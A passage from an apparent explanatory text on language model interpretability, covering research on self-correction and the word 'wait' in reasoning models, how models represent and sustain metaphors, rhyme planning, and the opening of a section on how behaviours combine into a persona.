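Three of these replies contain "wait", but only one of them ends with a better answer than it began with. Counting the word would also miss the reply that corrects the sum without comment.

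### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model had begun to reconsider its own reasoning after training that did not reward the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example conversations. It used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and a program rewarded only correct answers and the use of the right markers around the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of the model, called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

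Partway through training, the model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek also counted ten words that three people had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". These words became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

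Some of this increase may come from longer replies. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, close to the spike in "wait", and the replies immediately became much longer. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long argument. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that R1-Zero's replies to 500 maths questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted words per reply rather than per thousand words, the extra length alone could explain a five- to sevenfold rise. It would less easily explain the rise of "wait", which went from almost nothing to frequent use.

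### What the base models already did

Liu and colleagues also found a fair amount of reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning. In a reply about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave the correct formula. To count such cases, they combined a list of fairly unambiguous phrases, such as "double-check", with another language model's judgement. They left out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. Nearly all the base models they tested reflected at least sometimes. Llama models tended to write "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to write "re-evaluate". The researchers suspect these preferences come from the pretraining data.

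*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions two other attempts to reproduce R1-Zero that support the same conclusion. In one, self-reflection was present at the very start of training. In the other, the model corrected itself without using human-sounding phrases like "Wait, wait".

R1-Zero still reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning had an effect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints to find out whether such training can create the habit or only strengthen it. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning had started from a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points in these cases, but in 17 of them "wait" remained rarer than once in 20,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8 to 91.4 percent and wrote "wait"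 four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Similar expressions, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place.

Models learned the word "wait" much more reliably from training data. When developers fine-tuned similar base models on written-out reasoning, 13 of 14 began to use it regularly. In OLMo-3, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a later stage of pretraining to which the developer had added examples of reasoning.

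The exception among the 18 was a model built on Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning it wrote the word about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly in what looked like real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues think the behavior may have been latent in the base model, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning text.

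This comparison covers only the word "wait", and a model could learn to correct itself in other words. The base models also differ in other ways. Still, the comparison makes R1-Zero weaker evidence that models invent self-correction spontaneously, because its base model already wrote "wait" and sometimes followed it with a better attempt.

Evidence from inside a network also suggests that reasoning models build on representations their base models already have. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from its R1 models. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the original Llama's activations that made the fine-tuned model backtrack, or drop a line of reasoning and return to an earlier point, but did not make the original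 Llama do so. Fine-tuning had apparently given an existing representation a new use, as it may have done with features for unfamiliar names. They suspect that several other directions are also involved. Their result concerns fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning did to R1-Zero.

### How a reward for the answer can spread a habit

DeepSeek's algorithm generates 16 replies to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of reply $i$ is

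$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that in four of the 16 replies the model writes "Wait" at a certain point and rechecks a step, and three of these four reach the right answer. In the other 12 it doesn't recheck, and five of them are right. Half of all the replies are right, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each right reply therefore has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The average advantage is 0.5 for the replies with a recheck and about −0.17 for the rest.

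Under the simple update rule for reinforcement learning described earlier, the score of "Wait" then changes on average by

$$\overline{\Delta z} = \eta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar{A}_{\text{wait}} - \bar{A}_{\text{other}})$$

where $p$ is the probability of "Wait" at that point. In this example $p$ is 0.25 and the change is $0.125\,\eta$, so "Wait" becomes more likely.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why the starting model matters. If $p$ were 0.001 and the advantages stayed the same, the change would be almost 190 times smaller. A rare habit would grow slowly at first and much faster once it became common, which could be another reason for the late spike in R1-Zero. If a model practically never writes "Wait", there is nothing for training to reward, as in most of the runs Kou and colleagues studied.

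If replies that include rechecking do worse than the others, the same formula gives a negative change and the habit disappears. Kou and colleagues saw this happen in a small maths model that they had taught to open sentences with "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions. After fine-tuning, the model used the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never wrote the word in more than three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. At first, nearly half of its replies hit the length limit and received no reward, so the training might simply have favoured short replies. But the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens.

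How often a model writes "wait" depends on the training recipe, even when the base model is the same. OLMo-3's developer used a recipe that raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same base model for 400 steps, and the rate fell by about a fifth. They have not established which differences between the recipes matter.

Liu and colleagues found that the common form of DeepSeek's algorithm can make wrong answers longer, which could add more rechecking words such as "wait" without making the rechecking more useful. The algorithm divides each reply's influence by its length, so it discourages each token in a wrong 1,000-token reply by 1/1,000, but each token in a wrong 4,000-token reply by only 1/4,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and another scaling step, wrong answers no longer kept getting longer.

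### Features active before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the same distilled model as Ward and colleagues, at the moment just before it writes "wait". They used a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of two models at once, in this case the distilled model and its base. It produced 32,768 features for one middle layer. For each feature, the researchers estimated its contribution to the total probability $M$ of the various spellings of "wait":

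$$m_j = M - M_{f_j = 0}$$

The last term is the probability when feature $j$ is set to zero. They selected the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

The promoting features were mostly active where the model was backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied, and some were active where the model restarted or finished its reasoning. One was active on the full stop at the end of a chain of reasoning.

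The researchers then steered the model as it looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Strengthening a promoting feature often produced only "WaitWait" and similar strings, and weakening it removed the word "wait". Troitskii and colleagues suspect that many of these features only raise that word's score. Other features, mostly from the suppressing group, changed what the model did. Strengthening one made the model write that it had found the only solution, while weakening it produced "Wait a second, hold on" and a search for alternatives. Another sent the model back to its initial approach.

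Steering did not clearly improve the model's answers. On 100 maths problems, the model got 81 right without steering. The researchers then strengthened one feature at a time for the first 100 tokens. With each of three suppressing features, the model got between 79 and 84 right, a difference too small to mean much. With one promoting feature, it got 61 right. All four features lengthened the solutions by 21 to 45 percent. The steering examples also come from a single prompt, so they show effects the features can have but don't establish which effects are typical.

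### Recovering from a push off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied self-correction in models without special training for reasoning. They asked the models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and steered every token of the reply with a feature for an unrelated subject. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability, a feature for body positions made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although it also brought in a law of optics. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

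Such restarts occurred in 7.4 percent of nearly 5,000 steered replies, and in 3.8 percent the last attempt also scored higher than the first. None occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. Four smaller models recovered in less than 1 percent of cases, though this count includes only explicit restarts, not quiet returns to the subject.

To find features involved in the restarts, the researchers paired questions with the wrong replies and compared feature activations with those in correct pairs. They found 26 features that differed, about half of them more active on mismatched pairs and half less active. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of replies with restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while removing random features of similar activity produced no reduction. Over 146 traced episodes, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in replies without a correction,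 and 2.1 times as active after the correction. They evidently contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened when they were set to zero.

The model could be detecting the interference with its activations or responding to the off-topic words it had already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the off-topic beginnings to the model without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent with steering. About 95 percent of these corrections succeeded, compared with about half with steering. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so we don't need to assume that the model monitors its own activations.

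It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, with the steering still active. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful beginning, 30.4 when it continued from an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own corrections. An explicit correction may remind the model of the question more effectively than an ordinary passage does, or other features may help. The comparison may also favour the model's own corrections, because McKenzie and colleagues count an episode as a recovery only if the last attempt improved on the first.

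Two further experiments increased the number of restarts without making them more successful. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised the share of replies with restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, but the proportion that improved stayed about the same. Fine-tuning the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on more artificial corrections, which began with phrases like "Wait, that's not right", made it restart more often but did not raise its success rate. The researchers tried only one training recipe, without steering during training, so other methods might work better.

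### Changing an answer without words

Some experimental models reason without writing anything, by passing their activations through the same group of layers many times before producing a token. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied one with 3.5 billion weights. Its developers had trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its last layers can turn the activations into an answer after any repetition. Cui and Ye recorded its answer after each of 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions with four options.

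In one example, the model was told that starfish aren't fish and asked how they are classified. It first spread its probability over all the options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option had the highest probability for at least three repetitions in a row and a different option, which became the final answer, later did the same. They found reversals in 32 percent of cases.

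In 72 percent of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, such as "fish" in the starfish example. Cui and Ye compare this with 25 percent for a random choice among four options. But their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, so the figures seem to exclude reversals away from the right answer. If so, 33 percent is a fairer baseline, and 72 percent is still far above it. The model ended on the right answer in 52 percent of reversals.

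The model was also more accurate in cases with a reversal than in those without one, which Cui and Ye take as evidence that reversing helps. However, questions that lead to a reversal may differ from the others in further ways, and nobody tested what happens when reversals are prevented. The results show that a model can change a provisional answer, often for the better, without "wait" or any other word to trigger the change. They come from one small model and a purpose-built set of questions.

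### Whether the words do the work

In models that write out their reasoning, "wait" is more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each token at the start of a new paragraph. In a 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8 percent in wrong solutions and 15.4 percent in right ones. Difficult problems probably cause both more mistakes and more rechecking, so this difference does not show that the word does harm.

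Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing replies to the same question. They sampled 100 replies to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then checked whether the replies with reflection were more accurate than those without. On nearly half the questions, they were not. Even on the same question, the model might reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

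Hwang and colleagues also tracked when a solution becomes likely to succeed by interrupting the reasoning at many points, making the model answer, and recording the probability of the right answer. This probability usually rose in a sudden jump. A "wait" before the jump typically introduced a new idea, while one after it typically introduced a check of a finished answer. The distilled model had learned from about 800,000 examples. A model trained on only about 1,000 learned to write "wait" more readily than it learned to use it well. It wrote roughly one and a half times as many "waits" before the jump, but each was only about a quarter as likely to lead to a large rise in probability.

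When the researchers blocked a group of words associated with wrong solutions, such as "wait" and "alternatively", the distilled model's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent. The accuracy of the model trained on few examples rose from 70.2 to 71.2 percent. So most correct solutions did not depend on these words, although a model could replace them with others.

A more direct test is to check whether "wait" follows real errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" soon after 47.1 percent of the errors and 19.9 percent of the correct passages. Afterwards the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. The word had become a better signal of errors, but also a more frequent false alarm. If one passage in ten contained an error, the share of "waits" that followed one would be

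$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.737}{0.1 \times 0.737 + 0.9 \times 0.254} \approx 0.24$$

so about three in four would be unnecessary.

Models without this kind of training can be much worse at signalling their errors. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, asked four open models to state their confidence after every step of a maths solution. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95.1 and 99.9 percent. Stated confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6 percent of the other models'. The activations may contain more information than the models state, as they do for facts.

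Theron then cut solutions off after the wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with 95 or 10 percent, and let the models continue. In another condition, Theron added "Wait, I think" followed by a statement that the step contained an error. Theron also inserted the percentages after correct steps to see how often the models still reached the right answer.

| Model | Errors corrected after "95%" | After "10%" | After "Wait" | Correct solutions kept after "95%" | After "10%" |
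|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The inserted doubt caused the improvement, since the two percentages differed in nothing else. But Theron had supplied the information that the models lacked, which was where the error was. The same doubt after a correct step led them to discard good work. For Llama, a "10%" after an error gained 10.2 percentage points, and after a correct step it lost 13.0. If a share $q$ of the doubts fall on real errors, inserting them helps only if

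$$10.2\,q > 13.0\,(1 - q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.56.

The gap between how often the models backtracked and how often they corrected errors was widest when the prompt also told them to re-examine their work if their confidence fell below 50 percent. With that prompt, after a stated confidence of "10%", Llama backtracked in 92.3 percent of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7 percent of those from correct ones. It corrected only 32.5 percent of the errors and kept only 53.4 percent of the correct solutions.

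Even successful backtracking may be less efficient than starting again. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained very small models on two kinds of puzzle. Some learned from complete records of a search, including dead ends, while others learned only from correct solutions and could make several independent attempts. With equal computing power, backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The CountDown backtracking model had copied inefficient search patterns from its examples, because next-token training teaches a model to predict mistakes as well as corrections. Reinforcement learning then helped the backtracking model find better strategies. It also improved single attempts by the model trained only on solutions, but made that model's repeated attempts less effective.

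## Recognising and sustaining metaphor

Continuing a metaphor, like self-correction, requires a model to use what it wrote earlier. If it describes a company as a ship, its next few sentences have to make sense for both ships and companies. Continuing the metaphor is a different task from noticing that "ship" is figurative, working out what the comparison means, or coming up with it, and a model could be good at any of these four tasks and poor at the others. Most research concerns recognising and interpreting metaphors in single sentences.

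### What an extended metaphor requires

Suppose a model has written this passage: "The company was an overloaded ship, and its debts were the cargo. All winter it sat low in the water. In March the new director began throwing crates overboard."

To continue it, the model has to keep track of two subjects. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory, from 1980, calls the subject under discussion (the company) the target domain, and the one that supplies the images (the ship) the source domain. The model also has to track the mapping, or which part of one domain stands for which part of the other:

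| Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|
| Ship | Company |
| Cargo | Debts |
| Sitting low in the water | Being close to bankruptcy |
| Throwing crates overboard | Getting rid of debts |

*Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts* (2024) treats such a mapping as an analogy with four terms. One of its examples compares zeal to a volcano and indecisiveness to the grass that cannot grow on its peak. The text may leave out some of the terms. In the ship passage, for example, the reader has to infer what sitting low in the water stands for.

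The model must also judge which further images fit. A storm could stand for a recession and a harbour for solvency, but the colour of the sails has no obvious counterpart. Selling the cargo at the next port would be a mistake, even though real ships do it, because the cargo stands for debt and a company can't make money by selling what it owes. A model could write that continuation just by learning that "ship" makes "cargo" and "port" more likely, so nautical vocabulary is weak evidence that a model is following the mapping.

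### A subspace for metaphorical sentences

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for the part of a model's activations that distinguishes metaphorical sentences from literal ones. They used short template sentences, such as "The book is a puzzle" for nouns and "The welcome is warm" for adjectives. The largest of their three collections had adjectives from eight domains, including temperature, taste and texture, used both metaphorically, as in that welcome, and literally, as in warm coffee. Each prompt gave a few labelled examples and a new sentence, and ended just before the new sentence's label. Seven open models with 7 to 72 billion weights labelled 80.5 to 91.1 percent of this collection correctly. The researchers dropped a collection of verbs because the models did too poorly on it, so the study doesn't cover figurative verbs such as "flooded" and "leaked".

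Li and colleagues began with activation patching between pairs such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". Copying activations from one run to the other affected the label mainly at the differing word, the full stop after the sentence, the token just before the full stop, and the end of the prompt. The first and last effects are unsurprising, because patching there swaps the words or the nearly finished answer. But the full stop is the same in both sentences, so any difference there must come from information that attention moved to it. They suggest that this information is whether the sentence is metaphorical. It could also be something simpler, such as the subject of the sentence, because patching copies the whole activation.

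To narrow it down, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions, or subspace, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in it:

$$h' = h - RR^\top h + RR^\top s$$

The columns of $R$ are the learned directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The formula removes the part of $h$ along these directions and inserts the corresponding part of $s$, which represents the opposite kind of sentence. Training adjusts $R$ so that the swap changes the label as reliably as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the two-number network invented earlier to explain patching, only the second number affected the output, so training would find the direction (0, 1). The swap would then change the activation for "The pipe leaked for a week" from (2, 1) to (2, 2), taking the second number from "The story leaked within a week."

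The real subspaces had 16 or 32 directions, out of thousands. On held-out sentences, the swap flipped the label in 64 percent of cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 84 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, with the other five models in between. These rates alone don't show that the subspace represents metaphor, because the search favours any subspace that raises the score of the other label, whether or not the model normally uses that subspace to choose a label.

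Comparisons between domains give some evidence that the subspaces capture something general. A subspace trained on all eight domains flipped more labels than one trained on a single domain, in every model and every domain. For adjectives of depth in Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 91 percent compared with 34 percent. The pooled subspace also had far more training data, so Li and colleagues retrained it for Gemma 2 9B on only 255 examples, the size of the smallest domain. It still did better in six of the eight domains, though clearly in only five, and did worse for light and temperature. This shows that examples from other domains help, but because the pooled data included every domain, it doesn't show that the subspace would work on a kind of metaphor absent from its training.

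The researchers also tried the simpler mean difference between metaphorical and literal activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed this difference from noun sentences and added it to literal adjective sentences. The label probabilities moved 67 percent of the way to their average for metaphorical sentences, compared with 47 percent when the difference came from adjective sentences. The probe described earlier could have detected only abstract subjects such as "wit". This is less likely for the noun direction, because the noun sentence "The book is a puzzle" has a concrete subject. A push towards the word "metaphoric" could still explain the transfer, because both tasks use the same labels.

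One experiment used free text instead of labels. The researchers gave each model a sentence such as "The pavement was icy", asked what "icy" meant, and steered every token of the reply. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained the word as "extremely cold and slippery", but with steering it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". Such changes were much less common than flipped labels. Steering at natural strength did little in most models. At five times that strength, steering with the subspace changed 12 to 47 percent of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, depending on the model, and steering with the mean difference changed 26 to 52 percent. Steering from metaphorical to literal changed 9 to 19 percent with the subspace and 3 to 28 percent with the mean difference.

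Another language model judged whether each explanation was metaphorical. Its instructions counted emotional properties as metaphorical, so a vector that merely promoted emotional words would have scored well. One reply suggests this happened to some extent. A model steered towards a literal reading of "smooth player" described a flat surface that was "not necessarily emotionally complex". One of the researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 79 percent.

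This task was to identify the meaning of an adjective, so it tests interpreting metaphors more than writing them. Li and colleagues suggest that their subspace may be specialised for labelling, and that models might use another representation, at another position, when they write. The study used only short English sentences that followed a pattern, with no poems, natural prose or metaphors longer than a sentence.

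### Understanding or matching words

Other researchers have questioned whether models need to represent metaphor to do well on tests of it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, gave seven open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. In one pair, the first sentence was "Came the Spring with all its blunder", and the second replaced "blunder" with "splendor". They then had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. Accuracy usually fell on the literal versions, which should have been easier if metaphor had been the main difficulty. The results below are for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall. Edit distance is the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other.

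| Collection | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, literal | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 24 | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 35 | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 37 | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 36 | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 108 | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does. Four of the collections consist largely of sentences that people made by swapping a few words, so a model can often answer correctly from how similar the two sentences are. Accuracy fell most in the two collections where the rewriting most increased the distance between the two sentences.

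The evidence for overlap is suggestive, but overlap doesn't explain everything in the table. Meta4XNLI, the only collection of naturally written sentences, had by far the largest distance, yet the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Part of that distance comes from its longer sentences, because the measure doesn't correct for length. Length probably explains little of the fall, though, because the rewriting added only about one token per sentence.

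The rewriting also introduced errors. "Her mind is a steel trap" became a sentence about a "very sharp" mind, which is still a metaphor. "She was Channel's muse" became a statement that she had worked as a model, which no longer implied that she was a muse. Qwen's new answer was therefore right, but the old answer key counted it as wrong. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri describe these kinds of error but don't count each kind, so it isn't clear how much of the fall comes from reduced overlap.

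Their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" have the same length and differ by one word, so neither overlap nor length can explain the different labels. But a model that represents a sentence as metaphorical can still answer an inference question by comparing words, if that usually works. To test whether the model also uses the representation, researchers could ablate the metaphor subspace while it answers the inference questions. If accuracy fell on the metaphorical pairs but not on well-made literal ones, the model would be using the representation to interpret the sentences.

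Stronger models also rely on superficial cues. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on sentences that each contained a metaphorical word, then replaced that word with a related one of the wrong part of speech. For example, "The council appealed by case stated" became "The council complainant by case stated". After the replacement, the share of sentences identified as metaphorical rose from 29 to 46 percent for DeepSeek-R1, from 30 to 39 percent for o3-mini and from 29 to 37 percent for GPT-4o. All the original sentences contained a metaphor, so the higher scores may only mean that the models were more likely to label an odd sentence metaphorical. The starting scores were low partly because words such as "appealed" count as metaphors here,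 although few readers would notice one.

Ye and colleagues also asked models for twenty literal replacements for each metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. For more than half of the less familiar metaphors, DeepSeek-R1's two lists shared at least one word. This suggests that some of its associations don't depend on context, though one shared word in lists of twenty is weak evidence, and the same replacement may be right both times. A strong association can mislead a model. One model interpreted "The monks had the honor of a lawyer", a joke about lawyers, to mean that the monks "had the privilege of legal representation".

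The format of a test can matter as much as the model. When Ye and colleagues made four-option questions from Fig-QA metaphors, all seven models they tested, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to DeepSeek-R1, scored between 46 and 52 percent. Such similar scores from different models suggest a problem with the questions. On yes-or-no questions from Fig-QA, the three largest models in Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's study scored 82 to 89 percent.

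*M³R-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can detect metaphors that combine images with text and name their source and target. GPT-5.5 did better than the much older GPT-4o on some measures and worse on others, so general progress between the two models didn't bring consistent improvement. This result may not apply to metaphors in text alone or to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Familiar images

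Models can easily produce an extended metaphor, at least when the comparison is familiar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) quotes different models answering a request for a metaphor about time with "Time is a river". One of them continued the image for several sentences, with moments as drops of water and people as boats in the current. The mapping is consistent, but rivers, drops, boats and currents often occur together in writing about time. The model could have learned the whole set from such writing instead of working out which images fit.

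*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which traces such similarities between outputs back to base models, includes a less successful example. It describes doubt as "a shadow that follows you through a room full of sunlight". To get rid of it, you have to draw the curtains and show it that darkness is harmless. The images of light and darkness go together well enough, but they stop mapping clearly onto doubt. It is hard to say what the curtains stand for, and by the end the doubt itself needs reassurance.

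Research on long stories gives some indication of how well models keep other details consistent. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, so long stories did not have many more per page than short ones. However, a story can be free of contradictions and still use muddled metaphors.

### Writing towards a rhyme

The closest evidence that a model carries a choice through a passage comes from rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

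The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between. They promoted features that are typically active before comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used a different transition that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their set of features may have missed the plan. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Some of these lines lead naturally to the word, such as one about shelves of books "lined with stories, vibrant and green".

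Smaller open models show less of this kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that prepares for it (backward planning). Qwen3 14B does both over a very short distance. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it choose "an" over "a". In couplets, steering the larger models at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the new words leading up to the rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had.

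Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more evidence of preparation. They took couplets by 23 models, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete what remained. The new last word had the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the words before it were already leading towards that rhyme. Steering a single token could also change the rhyme, and did so consistently at the last word of the first line. A plan is not the only explanation for that result, because the word determines the rhyme, and a model with no plan could attend to it on reaching the end of the second line. Steering would then have the same effect.

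*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by patching the rhyme word and the line break separately. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information, and patching the line break made it switch to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples. The other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, depended on the rhyme word throughout.

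Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced that poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Steering at the same place strongly affected the next word but not the rhyme. With one set of features, the new line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples.

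These results make planned metaphor plausible, because they show that at least one model can choose a word several tokens in advance and adapt its sentence to it. In the rabbit couplet, the model did this by writing a simile. But a rhyme plan needs only one word at a known place, while an extended metaphor needs a set of correspondences that may matter anywhere in the passage. A model can also reach a planned word through a comparison that makes little sense. In one successful injection, the model followed a line about a bot named Claude with "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

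A consistent metaphor doesn't require a plan either. A model could look back at "debts were the cargo" each time it generates a new image, just as most of Ma and Rui's models look back at the rhyme word.

Even if models plan metaphors, the methods used for rhyme might not detect it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that rhyme has dedicated features because poetry is common on the web. A search for similar groups of features for code and cooking found none, which left open whether the models plan in those areas.

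### How to test a sustained metaphor

A direct test would need passages in which the mapping changes but the imagery stays the same. One passage might read "The company was a ship, and its debts were the cargo. In March the crew threw half the cargo overboard. The company was now". A model that follows the mapping should favour a next word like "safer". If "savings" replaces "debts", it should favour "poorer". The nautical words are the same in both versions, so they cannot account for the difference.

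The word "savings" might still make "poorer" more likely regardless of the cargo. A control version would therefore have the crew throw half the food overboard, which has no place in the mapping. If $d$ is the score of "poorer" minus the score of "safer", the effect of the mapping is

$$m = \left(d_{\text{savings}} - d_{\text{debts}}\right)_{\text{cargo}} - \left(d_{\text{savings}} - d_{\text{debts}}\right)_{\text{food}}$$

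If the difference between savings and debts were 4 in the cargo version and 1 in the food version, $m$ would be 3. If it were 4 in both, $m$ would be 0, and the model would be responding only to the financial words.

Patching could then show where the model stores the mapping. The researcher would copy activations from the "savings" passage into the "debts" passage, one position at a time. If copying at the first full stop, or at "cargo" in the second sentence, made "poorer" more likely, the model would have carried the mapping forward to that point. If only copying at the word "debts" worked, even in late layers, the model would probably be attending back to that word.

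Jacopin's controls would be useful here. Copying a passage's activations into itself should change nothing, and copying them from a version that says "loans" instead of "debts" should barely change the answer. The subspace from Li and colleagues would not be enough to explain a positive result, because both passages are metaphorical and differ only in what the cargo stands for.

A test of planning would require the model to write the continuation itself. The researcher could ask for a paragraph that ends with an image from the same metaphor, and change the mapping just before the model begins. If the model plans ahead, both the final image and the sentences that prepare for it should change. Readers who don't know which passages were altered would judge whether each sentence fits the mapping, because a count of nautical words would also credit a sentence about selling the cargo that doesn't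 fit. The comparisons should also be new, because a model may have memorised the usual extensions of "time is a river".

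## How the behaviours combine into a character

If a chatbot refuses to help with a break-in, hedges about when an obscure bridge opened, and apologises when a user says the year is wrong, the three replies will probably sound as if the same courteous person wrote them. The features and directions behind these behaviours are at least partly different, so the common voice needs an explanation.

One explanation, which we can call the habit account, is that post-training teaches each behaviour separately. The behaviours would then sound alike because the same company chose the examples of refusals and apologies, and the same reward model scored both. Another explanation, the persona account, is that pretraining has already taught the model to write as many kinds of people, and post-training makes it write as one kind, the courteous professional. Such people decline politely, admit doubts and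 apologise for mistakes, so the model would acquire these behaviours together.

The common voice fits both accounts equally well. It is more informative to train a model on one behaviour and see which others change.

### The persona selection model

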